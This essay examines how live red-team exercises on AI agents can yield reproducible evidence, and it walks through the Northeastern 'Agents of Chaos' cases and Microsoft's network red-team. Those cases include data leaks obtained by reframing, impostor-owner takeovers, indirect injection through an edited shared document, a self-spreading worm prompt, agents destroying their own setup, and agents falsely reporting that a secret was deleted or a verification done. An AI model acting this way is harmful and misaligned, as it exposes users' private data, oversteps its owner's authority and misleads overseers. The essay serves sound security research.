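# How live red-team exercises on AI agents can yield reproducible scientific evidence

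## What a live exercise is and what kinds of claim it can support

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools such as email or a command shell (a text interface for running programs), and acts on the results. The agent framework is the software around the model that supplies the tools, a memory that outlasts a single conversation, a schedule, and the channels through which people reach the agent. When an agent goes wrong, it can send bad text to someone or delete a file, whereas a chatbot only produces the text.

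Each agent has an owner, the person with authority over it. Everyone else who can send it messages is a non-owner. The owner's instructions, a stranger's request and the contents of a web page all reach the model as text, and the model can mistake one for another. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives inside data the agent reads, such as a web page or an attached document.

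In a live exercise, several people interact freely with running agents for some period, and some of them try to cause failures. It draws on most of the following established methods for finding failures in such systems. In red-teaming, people act as adversaries and try to make the system misbehave. In penetration testing, an older practice from computer security, specialists try to break into a system with its operator's permission and report how they got in. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with fixed scoring, run the same way on every system. In a field experiment, researchers vary one condition among people or systems in their ordinary surroundings and compare the outcomes.

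Live exercises are attractive because red-teamers can look for failures that a benchmark's designers didn't think of. But *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) points out that red-teaming is often episodic, so a team finds an important weakness and then nobody tests the next version in the same way. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) adds that red-team work on agents often lacks standard scoring and repeatable comparison. Such exercises leave a set of anecdotes, sometimes with a percentage attached. Whether these count as evidence depends on the claim they are meant to support.

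### Four claims about one forwarded email

Suppose an agent manages Maria's mailbox. A stranger emails it, says he is a colleague of hers with an urgent deadline, and asks for the latest message from her doctor. The agent forwards it. People might draw four conclusions from this incident, each of which needs very different evidence: that the agent can leak private mail, that it leaks in some percentage of cases, that the talk of urgency caused the leak, and that a rival agent is safer.

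One well-documented case is enough to show that the agent *can* leak. The documentation has to show that the forwarded message is in the sent folder, that the logs record the agent and not a person sending it, and that Maria had given the stranger no permission. The claim then holds even if the next ten thousand strangers get nothing. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) documents a real leak much like this one.

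Calculating a rate requires a count of all attempts, including failed ones, and a defined population to which the rate applies. Say testers made 200 attempts to extract Maria's mail and 6 worked. The attack success rate is 3 percent per attempt. If those attempts were spread over 40 sessions (continuous runs of interaction) and each success came in a different session, the rate is 15 percent per session. Neither figure measures how often Maria's agent leaks mail in an ordinary week, when most people who write to her are not trying to steal anything.

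Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an attack success rate depends not only on the model but also on the method of attack, the scoring rule, the sampling and the threat model, which states who attacks, with what access, knowledge and effort, and what counts as success. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. Kaur also argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial, because the probes are not independent. Independent trials need a fresh start with no shared state. Thirty volunteers who spend a week on the same agent, swapping tricks and writing into the same memory, may therefore have produced far fewer trials than their message count suggests.

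The story alone can't show that urgency caused the agent to forward the message. The stranger mentioned a deadline, but he also posed as a colleague, and Maria's instructions to her agent may have been vague. Separating these possible causes takes a matched control, which is a copy of the test that lacks only the suspected cause. Here, the control would send the same request to the same agent without the deadline. If the agent forwards the message in 8 of 10 runs with the deadline and 7 of 10 without it, there is little reason to blame the deadline. A well-controlled test of this sort can establish a cause even when nobody knows how often real strangers plead urgency.

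The comparison with the rival is the most demanding of the four claims, and the one people make most casually. Suppose the rival leaked in 2 of 200 attempts and Maria's agent in 6 of 200. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three claims someone might make from such a result. The descriptive claim is that Maria's agent leaked more often in these attempts, which nobody disputes. The inferential claim is that the gap would hold for attacks beyond the ones tried, but with numbers this small, chance could easily have produced it. The evaluative claim is that the rival is safer, which depends on whether leaks under these attacks are a sensible measure of safety.

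Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The estimands, the quantities in the world that the measured numbers are meant to estimate, must be comparable, and the numbers must be valid measurements of them. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Increasing the sample size would not fix that mismatch. The mailbox comparison would have the same kind of problem if testers had one try each at the rival and unlimited tries at Maria's agent, or if a judge counted a leak from the rival only when the whole message went out. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, likewise states that success rates obtained under different threat models are not directly comparable.

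Even with the measurements in order, the comparison needs a large sample. Kaur calculates that an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent requires roughly 3,679 prompts for each system, and few groups of volunteers will get near that number by hand.

### Why one failure counts for more than many successes

Penetration testing looks for counterexamples to security claims. "No stranger can get Maria's mail out of this agent" is a claim about every stranger and every message, so one leak refutes it, but no number of failed attempts proves it. By the same logic, Shapira and colleagues say that showing a vulnerability takes "only a single concrete counterexample", while showing robustness takes extensive positive evidence.

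Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, states the asymmetry more exactly by dividing all systems into those that will avoid bad outcomes and those that will not. Watching a system fail shows that it belongs to the second group, but no observation can show that a system belongs to the first, because that would require watching it forever. A mailbox that has leaked nothing for five years may be secure, or it may not yet have faced a competent attacker.

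Herley argues that if nobody can ever show that a system is secure, then nobody can refute the claim that some precaution is *necessary* for security. For example, refuting "an agent that sends email without human approval is insecure" would require showing that some agent is secure without that approval, which can't be done for any agent. New attacks can therefore justify adding precautions, but no observation can show that a precaution is unnecessary. Recommendations that follow a live exercise need some care for this reason. Maria's leak shows that her present safeguards are insufficient, but not that any particular new one is required.

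A test that finds no harm may be only weak evidence of safety. By Kaur's figures, a system that does harm on one prompt in a thousand still has a 59 percent chance of getting through a 520-prompt test with no harm observed. If the trials are roughly independent, zero failures in 520 puts the failure rate below 0.57 percent, with 95 percent confidence, for prompts like those in the test. A clean result is stronger evidence against common failures, since a system that fails on 1 percent of prompts has less than a 5 percent chance of getting through 299 of them without failing. Random testing is very unlikely to find extremely rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that fails once in a billion times, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of hitting the failure. This is a good argument for using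 adversaries, who deliberately search for the worst case.

Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, reject the idea that a mathematical proof can guarantee a real system's security. A proof concerns a mathematical model, and observation could always show that the real system violates the model's assumptions. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers verified with 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. A few years later, the Spectre attack, which infers secrets from small differences in execution time, broke the confidentiality that the proof was supposed to guarantee.

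Herley and van Oorschot think security can be tested scientifically if researchers make narrower claims. One case is enough to refute a theory that something never happens under stated assumptions, provided the case meets those assumptions. Herley adds that the conditions must be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because after any year without a breach, the person who predicted one can reply that the attackers lacked motivation. In *Science of Security*, van Oorschot (2018) recommends looking at observable outcomes and naming the specific attacks that a defence is claimed to stop.

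Carlini and colleagues give the standard form for such a claim, which is a threat model that specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They write that without one, proposed defences are often either impossible to falsify or trivially falsifiable. A bounded claim about Maria's agent might be that a stranger who knows how the agent works, and can only send it fifty emails, will not obtain a message from the mailbox. Testers can try to refute this claim, and one success within its terms is enough. A tester who steals Maria's password learns something useful but does not refute the claim, because it doesn't cover stolen passwords.

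Spring, Moore and Pym go further in *Practicing a Science of Security*. They say that many arguments that security cannot be scientific presume the views of Logical Empiricism, a philosophical school whose positions later scholarship has largely modified or rejected. They may be right, but the case for bounded claims does not depend on this, because those claims meet Popper's fairly strict standard that a scientific claim must risk contradiction by observation.

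A claim can survive every test within its bounds while the attack that matters lies outside them. Böhme describes an Android tool for cropping images that marked the unwanted part as cropped but left the data in the file, so people who shared a cropped picture of a credit card could expose the part they had cropped out. A tester with a list of known security properties could easily have missed that flaw. Free exploration can find a failure that no existing threat model covers, and someone can then write a bounded claim about it and test that claim. Böhme recommends repairing both the system and the method that missed the flaw after each counterexample, then searching for the next counterexample.

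How much an exercise contributes to that loop depends on two conditions. First, the testers should state what belief they are testing, which Herley and van Oorschot complain that published attacks too often fail to do. People learn very little from a leak if everyone already thought the agent was leaky. Second, if the testers find nothing, somebody needs to know whether they would have found a leak had there been one. Kaur recommends a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. If testers cannot get mail out of a deliberately leaky agent, Maria learns almost nothing from their failure to get it out of hers.

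### Three senses of "reproducible"

Sources define "reproducible" differently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for getting consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* quotes the Association for Computing Machinery as defining "replicability" as a different team getting the same result with the original setup. *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis* attributes to the same association a version with the two words swapped. It is easier to say whether one is recomputing the results, repeating the case, or running a new exercise.

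Recomputing means applying the same scoring to the logs of Maria's exercise and getting 6 successes in 200 again. It doesn't require running an agent. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) shows that this can be done for work with commercial models. The project froze its prompts and outputs, and its workflow recalculates the tables offline. It counts a new call to a live model as a replication attempt. Recomputation catches arithmetic errors and undisclosed choices in the analysis, but it cannot catch flaws in the exercise itself, because biased logs give the same biased answer every time.

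Repeating the case means restoring Maria's agent to its earlier state and sending the stranger's message again. The agent may well do something different. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) reports that when agents analysed identical financial data three times, all three runs reached the same yes-or-no conclusion in only 70 to 85 percent of cases for three of the models, and in 45 percent or fewer for a fourth, Qwen3-32B. The samples were small, at twenty per condition. A single rerun can neither discredit the original report nor show that the agent leaks reliably. The useful result is how often the agent leaks over many reruns.

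An exercise may also become impossible to repeat because the models it tested are no longer available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested eight models through online services, and the providers withdrew four of them within ten weeks, so nobody can now run the study as specified. An exercise on commercial models can probably be repeated only for a limited time, and the original team may be the only people able to do it.

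Repeating an exercise with other testers and freshly installed agents tests whether the same conclusion holds. The individual attacks need not match. Suppose the conclusion was that strangers can obtain private mail by posing as colleagues. If a second group does this with different wording and a different mailbox, it confirms the conclusion and gives some reason to think that the weakness is not limited to the setup where it was first found. If the second group gets no mail, the result is harder to interpret. It can count against a claimed success rate, provided that the attackers and agents were comparable, but it does not change the fact that the first documented leak happened.

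## Two live deployments and what they recorded

The real leak that resembles Maria's happened in February 2026 at Northeastern University. Shapira and colleagues set up six agents and invited twenty AI researchers to interact with them and try to break them over two weeks. *Agents of Chaos* describes sixteen cases from the exercise. In April, Microsoft published a shorter account of attacks on a much larger group of agents. Both exercises found serious failures but did not produce a failure rate.

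### Six agents and twenty researchers

The Northeastern agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that lets users choose the model. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared a server on Discord, a group chat service. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and were on a second Discord server. The agents had email accounts, and each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with 20 gigabytes of storage. Northeastern Global News, the university's news service, reported that these machines existed only for the experiment and had no connection to anyone's personal email.

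An OpenClaw agent keeps its long-term notes, daily log and operating instructions in text files, and it can edit all of them. A conversation with one person can therefore change how the agent later behaves with someone else. The team loosened OpenClaw's default settings. The agents could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and had no restrictions on their tools.

The exercise began with a structured task: the team gave the agents the names of lab members and told them to email each person a greeting. The rest was unscripted, and volunteer researchers attacked however they liked, though some of their requests were harmless. Shapira and colleagues use words such as "refused" and "believed" only for what the agents visibly did and wrote, which is the safest way to read their cases.

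### Three failures

In the first case, the study's lead author, who did not own Ash, asked it to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, then revealed in a public Discord channel that a secret existed. She asked it to delete the email about the password, but nobody had given Ash a tool for deleting email. It offered partial workarounds, she kept pressing, and it eventually proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved, then confirmed when Ash asked. Ash wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and he had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

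This is good evidence that such a failure can happen, because the owner inspected the mailbox himself and did not rely on Ash's report. The cause is less certain. Shapira and colleagues blame a lack of common sense. They also suggest a conflict between obeying the owner and keeping a stranger's secret, though they concede that the case doesn't establish one. A more mundane possibility is that most of the damage resulted from the missing tool. If Ash had been able to delete a single email, it might have done only that, and its only failure would have been following a stranger's orders.

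The leak involved Jarvis. The team invented an owner for it, a freelance designer called Danny, and planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in his mail. A researcher then contacted Jarvis on Discord with a story about a project, mentioned Danny, and asked for a list of recent emails, citing an approaching deadline. Jarvis listed six. It had refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when the researcher asked for the text of each email, it supplied them with the Social Security and bank account numbers unredacted. When the researcher told it to check its work, Jarvis returned all eighteen conversations it had received in the twelve hours in question.

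On the project's website, Shapira and colleagues say Jarvis exposed the data "through reframing alone". This causal claim has the same weakness as blaming urgency for Maria's leak. The successful request differed from the refused one in its wording, but it also came with a cover story, a deadline and an answer Jarvis had already given.

In the third failure, Ash accepted an impostor as its owner. Discord lets people change their display names, but every account keeps a permanent ID. After Ash refused several of a researcher's requests for sensitive information, the researcher changed their display name to match the owner's and tried again in the same channel. Ash checked the ID and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of ownership. It followed the researcher's instructions to delete the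 files that held its memory, tool settings and character, change its own name, and reassign administrative access.

Of the three, this case comes closest to an experiment, since the agent and the trick stayed the same while the channel changed. But only the old channel contained a record of which ID belonged to whom and a string of requests that Ash had already labelled suspicious. Either could explain why Ash refused there. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's instructions, and repeating the trick with only that change would show how much it helps. They also mention that several researchers tried and failed to pass as the owner before anyone succeeded, but they don't give the number of tries, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

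### Two attacks that failed

On 10 February a researcher tried to use Ash to attack other agents by having it post a fake system notice on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The notice contained encoded instructions for any agent that read it. Ash decoded the instructions, identified them as an attempt to steal data, and refused to post them. The researcher then hid instructions in an image, entered fake configuration commands, and added tags that falsely claimed authority. Ash refused more than fourteen variants. Even if the attempts had been independent, that many refusals would set only a loose upper limit on the failure rate.

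A better reason for caution came the next day, when another researcher succeeded with an indirect injection against the same agent. The researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for its Discord server and store a link to it in memory, then edited the document to add instructions disguised as holidays with special rules. Ash refused roughly half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case. It tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and it removed people from the server after the researcher added a list of banned members. The fourteen earlier refusals are therefore evidence only about fairly blatant injections. The refusal rate of roughly half can't be applied elsewhere either, because the researcher used the refusals to improve the attack.

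The other resisted attack fits the description less closely. The lead author separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. Later their owner reminded both agents to check their email, and each posted a summary of its recent activity in a channel they shared. Replying to Mira's summary, Doug warned that the same person was trying the same thing on both of them and called it social engineering, meaning manipulation aimed at getting access. Mira answered that it would stop complying with such requests.

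Shapira and colleagues looked for the new policy in Mira's memory files and found no lasting entry, so it is unclear whether Mira would have refused the next request. One more request to move a file would have been informative. Calling this a resisted attack is also generous, since Mira had already done what the attacker wanted. The case does document that one agent can pass a warning to another without a person telling it to, which is interesting whether or not the warning lasted.

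### What the logs and cases support

Shapira and colleagues published Discord logs and transcripts of the agents' sessions, and linked each case to the relevant ones. To build the website, they had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, compare the paper with the logs and add links to the evidence, while one of the researchers reviewed each section. Doug and Mira supplied cleaned-up, redacted copies of their own logs. It is odd for subjects of a study to edit the evidence about themselves, though nothing suggests that they removed anything important. Outsiders can still check many of the quoted exchanges, which is more than they can do with most anecdotes.

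Shapira and colleagues aimed to establish that critical vulnerabilities exist, and the documented cases are enough to show that. They write that their goal "was not to statistically estimate failure rates", and they call their experiments simple and not robust.

Some claims in their discussion go beyond what the sixteen cases show. They argue that prompt injection is a structural feature of these agents, because the model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. That may well be right, but the argument rests on how language models work and would be just as strong without the cases. In one case, Ash had named a researcher in a public post without asking, and the researcher used the grievance to extract one concession after another, until Ash agreed to leave the server. The team suspects that training the model to be helpful and responsive to distress made this possible, but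 testing that would take a comparison with a model trained differently.

Several features of the exercise limit the claims it can support. Nobody assigned researchers to agents, so the amount of testing varied with people's interests. Ash appears in at least half of the sixteen cases. An agent that attracts more attackers will probably produce more failures, and more refusals too, even if it is no weaker than the others. There is also no full count of attempts, since Shapira and colleagues say they did not document every unsuccessful one and that it was sometimes hard to tell where an attempt failed. The first case also began as a test of whether Ash would keep a secret, but the damage happened in a way nobody had planned.

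The cases don't support a comparison of the two models. The website lists ten vulnerabilities, of which eight involve only the Kimi agents, one only the Claude agents, and one both. But there were twice as many Kimi agents, and they were on a different server from the Claude agents, with different owners and a different history of attacks. Those differences could produce a gap this large even if the models were equally vulnerable.

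People also did a good deal of the agents' work. OpenClaw can prompt an agent to act every thirty minutes or at scheduled times, but the agents rarely used this feature, and people initiated most of their actions. Setting up the email accounts took significant human help. An instruction to check email and reply when appropriate needed several days of refinement because the agent kept answering messages it had already answered. A person also kept a conversation between two agents going by stepping in every few messages. The conversation seemed endless, and the agents' owner panicked and shut one of them down.

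The team then followed up this anecdote by trying to produce such a loop on purpose. A researcher made four attempts with different methods. In the last, Ash and Flux had instructions to answer each other's messages, and they did so for about an hour before stopping on their own. The attempts showed that the agents could be drawn into a long, wasteful exchange, but did not produce an endless one.

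An upgrade to OpenClaw partway through the deployment fixed scheduled jobs that had often failed to run. The project's pages give different dates for the upgrade, 8 and 10 February. Ash wiped its email setup on 7 February and accepted the false owner on 10 February, so those two failures may have occurred on different versions of the framework. Earlier attacks also left traces in the agents' memories, and some supplied material for later attacks, so the sixteen cases are better read as a connected history than as separate trials.

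### Was it fair to let strangers in?

OpenClaw is meant for one trusted user, and its security recommendations advise against giving untrusted people direct access to channels such as Discord. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes isolating agents and controlling who can talk to them as a core tenet of securing them. The Northeastern team did the opposite and also gave the agents more freedom in the shell. An unsympathetic reader could say that the researchers removed the protections and then reported the predictable result.

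Shapira and colleagues concede that their setup does not follow the recommendations and is best considered a "homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system". They respond that publicly deployed agents will inevitably face situations like these, and that they wanted to identify the risks of autonomy and delegation, not to criticise an unfinished product. They also point to Moltbook, which registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks. This is evidence that many agents meet other agents, but not that many owners let strangers give their agents orders. Nothing in OpenClaw prevents an owner from doing so, however, and some presumably will.

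*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which includes an analysis of OpenClaw's code from the month of the exercise, gives some support for the choice of framework. It describes OpenClaw as highly representative of current agents, because companies often take inspiration from open-source projects like it or build directly on their code. Weaknesses in the framework therefore matter to more people. The paper does not settle whether the Northeastern team deployed OpenClaw realistically.

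The disagreement is about the threat model, and it affects some cases more than others. The false owner needed access to Discord, so that case doesn't refute claims about an agent that only its owner can message. The researcher who got Danny's mail out of Jarvis also worked through Discord. The same request might succeed by email, but that would need its own test. The lead author sent a series of emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes, and the email server stopped working after the tenth. That failure is harder to dismiss because anyone who knows the agent's address can send it email, and an agent that manages a mailbox has to deal with mail from strangers even if its owner restricts access to Discord.

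So the objection limits what the exercise shows about OpenClaw when it is used as its developers recommend. The exercise still shows that agents with this much access can fail badly when several people talk to them, so an owner planning to share an agent with colleagues has good reason to take the cases seriously.

### More than a hundred agents on one platform

The Northeastern agents spent most of their time waiting for people. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an exercise in which a timer activated each agent every few minutes, and the agents dealt largely with one another. The exercise took place on an internal platform. Its more than 100 agents ran on OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class variants. Each agent acted for a human user and could post in a public forum, send direct messages, schedule meetings, and trade goods for a platform currency.

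The platform's protections included voting. Agents voted on each other's posts, and a low score cut off access to certain tools. The platform also limited tool use and made each agent wait thirty minutes between posts. When the red team began its attacks, the agents had already built up weeks of conversations and reputations. They therefore had reasons to trust each other, which is hard to recreate in a fresh test.

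One attack worked like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In a message presented as a game, the attacker asked one agent to send back its user's private data and pass the instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The attack used more than 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the victims.

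Six out of six doesn't establish a success rate of 100 percent, because the six agents formed one chain that began with one message. If the first agent had refused, the message would have gone no further and the count might have been zero out of one. Microsoft Research doesn't report how many times the team tried this or how it chose the six. The result shows that a worm of this kind can spread, but not how often it would.

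In a second attack, the attacker manipulated a well-regarded agent into posting a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting details. One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes. The agent that made the post wrote 108 of the comments itself, or 36 percent. The attacker also prompted "a small number" of other agents to comment and upvote, and without knowing how many, we can't tell how much of the response was spontaneous. It would also help to know how many comments an ordinary accusation, or a true one, attracts on this platform.

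The third attack exploited the agents' caution. The attacker registered three accounts with official-sounding names. Each account contacted a victim about the same invented audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it, so an agent that tried to check the story was checking it with the attacker. One victim named five of its message partners and summarised their private conversations. Another agent added text from the attacker to its own instructions. A third agent reported that it had already completed the verification, but the system logs contradicted this. Microsoft Research writes that "many agents" complied and "a subset" resisted, which could describe almost any compliance rate.

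In the fourth, the attacker reached a target through an intermediary. The attacker told one agent that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about that agent's setup and report back. The intermediary expanded this terse instruction into a friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, the target disclosed its user's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. The attacker never contacted the target, and the messages the target received did not reveal who had started the exchange. Detecting the attack would have required tracing messages across the whole platform.

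Microsoft Research concludes that none of these patterns can be reproduced by testing agents in isolation. This is true almost by definition for the complete patterns, since a worm needs other agents to spread to. But a tester could check parts of them in isolation, such as whether one agent will hand over private data after one message from a stranger who calls it a game. The account gives no results for the same agents tested alone, so it does not show how much of the danger comes from the network and how much from agents that would have failed anyway.

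The total number of attempts, the number of people attacking, the length of the exercise, and a breakdown of failures by model are also missing. That breakdown would be especially useful because the platform mixed older and newer models, and the worst behaviour might have come mainly from the older ones. Microsoft Research says that controlled benchmarks and evaluations could help quantify the risks.

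The most hopeful observation was that a few agents began to warn others about suspicious messages without being told to. One wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research takes this as a sign that a few agents can spread a protective norm through a network. The echoed language suggests that the manifesto had some influence, but the agents had also seen more attacks by then, and a repeated trick may become easier to recognise. To help separate these explanations, researchers could randomly split a new group of agents evenly between two copies of the platform and post the manifesto on only one.

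## Designing the exercise: lessons from field experiments and penetration testing

The Northeastern researchers chose which agents to attack, how, and for how long. Organisers can make some of these choices in advance and still leave the attackers free to improvise. Economists know a lot about running experiments outside the laboratory, and penetration testers have working rules for letting people attack a system. At least one team of security researchers has drawn on both fields.

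### A security exercise that was also an experiment

Sommestad and Hallberg (2012), in *Cyber Security Exercises and Competitions as a Platform for Cyber Security Experiments*, argued for running experiments inside such events. *The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data* (2019) is more sceptical about capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into prepared systems to collect hidden files. It argues that these contests are rarely meant to measure how people perform or think, and favours large controlled experiments. Its example is an experiment that Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues (2019) describe in detail in *The Tularosa Study*.

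The Tularosa team hired professional red-teamers through contractors and asked them to break into a simulated company network. Some copies of the network contained decoys, fake machines that respond to scans much like real ones but that nobody can break into. Some participants read a warning that there might be deception on the network, whether or not their copy had decoys. This gave four groups, including a control group with neither decoys nor a warning. Each participant worked alone for a day on a separate copy of the network, which had 50 real machines and, for the decoy groups, 50 decoys. The team did not tell participants which machines to attack or how.

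*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 123 of the 139 participants, in groups of 35, 28, 30 and 30. The researchers dropped a session of five people because of problems with data collection, a session of ten because it started late, and one person who didn't meet the selection criteria. These reasons have little to do with how well anyone attacked, so the exclusions probably did not bias the comparison.

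Participants without decoys reported an average of 6.5 successful break-ins, against 1.4 for those with decoys. The paper also gives separate averages of 2.3 and 1.9 for the two decoy groups, which can't combine to 1.4 unless the calculations left out different people. The gap is large either way. These figures are self-reported, but screen recordings show a difference in the same direction. In the recordings, 13 people without decoys copied valuable files, against 6 with decoys, a difference just short of statistical significance.

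### Which attackers, which agents, and how natural a setting

Harrison and List (2004), in *Field Experiments*, propose six factors for judging how close an experiment is to ordinary life: the people, the information they bring, the goods, the task and its rules, the stakes, and the environment. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, restates the four types of experiment distinguished in the 2004 paper. The types differ in who takes part, whether the setting is natural, and whether people know they are in a study. The last column of the table below adapts each type to AI agents.

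| Type of experiment | Participants | Setting | Know of the study? | Possible version with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Convenient volunteers | Built for the study | Yes | Students attack a toy mail agent |
| Artefactual field | People from the group of interest | Built for the study | Yes | Professional attackers try the toy agent |
| Framed field | People from the group of interest | Natural | Yes | Professional attackers try an agent that does a company's real work |
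| Natural field | People from the group of interest | Natural | No | Researchers vary a defence on a working agent and count strangers' attacks |

Under this scheme, the Tularosa study is roughly an artefactual field experiment. The Northeastern exercise was more like a laboratory experiment than its free-for-all style suggests, because its attackers were AI researchers and its agents existed only for the exercise.

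List argues that laboratory and natural experiments control different things, so the table does not rank them from most to least control. A laboratory researcher controls the environment but has little control over who agrees to take part. In a natural experiment nobody has to agree, but the researcher has to accept the environment as it is. An exercise that asks for volunteers will tend to attract people who expect to be good at breaking agents or to enjoy it.

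Harrison and List add that a laboratory task can reduce experimental control instead of increasing it if the task is artificial to the participants. List describes professional bidders who avoid overpaying in the kind of auction they know, but overpay in an unfamiliar laboratory format. A professional attacker without their usual tools could likewise look less dangerous than they are. The Tularosa team let participants request publicly available tools in advance, but not proprietary ones, and participants rated the tools 3.51 out of 5.

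People also behave differently when they are watched. In a common laboratory game, a person receives money and may give some to a stranger, and 60 to 80 percent of people give something. List cites a version in which people first earned the money and then chose in full anonymity, and over 95 percent gave nothing. A volunteer whose colleagues will read the logs may similarly avoid cruel or tedious manipulation that a thief would use.

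The choice of agents needs as much care as the choice of attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. One model joined only for the second main wave, three could not process images and so faced 29 scenarios instead of 37, and three used an extra reasoning step that the organisers had disabled for the rest. There were practical reasons for these differences, but each makes the models' overall success rates a little harder to compare. If the aim is to compare models, each should have the same tools, mailboxes and neighbours.

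### What attackers know and what they may do

Penetration testers usually distinguish attackers by their inside knowledge. One attacker might know only the address of Maria's mail agent, another might know its framework and the names of her colleagues, and a third might have read its instruction files. If the third attacker succeeds, the first might still fail, so an exercise should assign each attacker a level of knowledge and report results separately for each level.

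Dziemian and colleagues are unusually clear about what their attackers knew and controlled. The attackers controlled one fixed piece of data, such as an email or part of a web page. They could read the whole conversation leading up to it and knew which harmful action they had to cause. They did not see the full definitions of the agent's tools, and the agent took only one turn. The researchers call the resulting rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because real attackers usually know less. That is fair for attackers of similar skill and persistence, but a better attacker with the same knowledge could exceed the bound.

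The organisers also have to decide how specific the attackers' task should be. In the competition, every scenario named one harmful action, such as marking an important deadline email as read. The Tularosa team set no such target, because collecting "flags" would have changed how the professionals behaved and might have given away the decoys. This made the task more realistic, but some participants didn't know when they had finished, and the researchers had no single measure of success.

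Penetration testers put the limits in a document called the rules of engagement. A bulletin on security testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2008) defines these as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before the test starts. For an agent exercise, the rules should specify which accounts and machines are in scope, which methods are forbidden, and who can stop a session. The Tularosa team put the network's time server out of bounds because an attack on it would have ruined the timestamps on everyone's data.

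Each rule also narrows the conclusions Maria can draw. If the rules forbid flooding the mail server, she can't infer from the absence of a crash that the server would withstand flooding. Staff need rules too, because in a comparison they could easily help one set of agents more than the other without noticing. Shapira and colleagues often had to install software by hand when their agents got stuck, and sometimes used a separate coding agent to repair the machine. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend documenting every human intervention. Agreeing beforehand on when staff may intervene would be better still.

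### Why a hunt for holes spreads effort unevenly

A company that pays for a penetration test wants to find its weaknesses, so a good tester drops poor leads and follows promising ones. Suppose a tester has ten hours for two equally weak agents. She tries each for half an hour, gets a lucky success with one, and spends the remaining nine hours on it. Her report might list twelve vulnerabilities in that agent and none in the other. She has used her time sensibly, but her counts give almost no information about which agent is weaker.

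Prizes can strengthen this tendency. Dziemian and colleagues offered $40,000 in prizes. To spread the attacks across models, they hid the models behind made-up names that differed for each participant, so the model shown first was effectively random. But participants could switch models at any time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts, compared with about 12,000 for Claude Opus 4.5.

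Dziemian and colleagues argue that the ranking still reflects the models. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and success rates showed no clear relationship with the number of attackers. This is fairly persuasive evidence that the gap between Gemini's 8.5 percent and Claude's 0.5 percent reflects the models. It is much less persuasive for models ranked close together, because the number of attackers doesn't measure their skill or persistence, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

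An organiser who wants to compare agents can pay people for completing their assigned sessions, whether or not the attacks work. But people with guaranteed pay may not try very hard. A modest bonus for successful attacks, the same for every agent, would probably help, provided that nobody can switch to an easier agent to earn it.

### Assigning people to agents

The statistician Ronald Fisher worked out the basic method for field experiments on farm plots in the 1920s. *Field Experiments in Economics* (Levitt and List, 2008) summarises it as replication, blocking and randomisation. Replication means giving each treatment to several plots. Blocking means grouping similar plots and comparing treatments within each group. Randomisation means assigning treatments to plots by chance, so that the experimenter can't put a favoured fertiliser on the best soil, even by accident.

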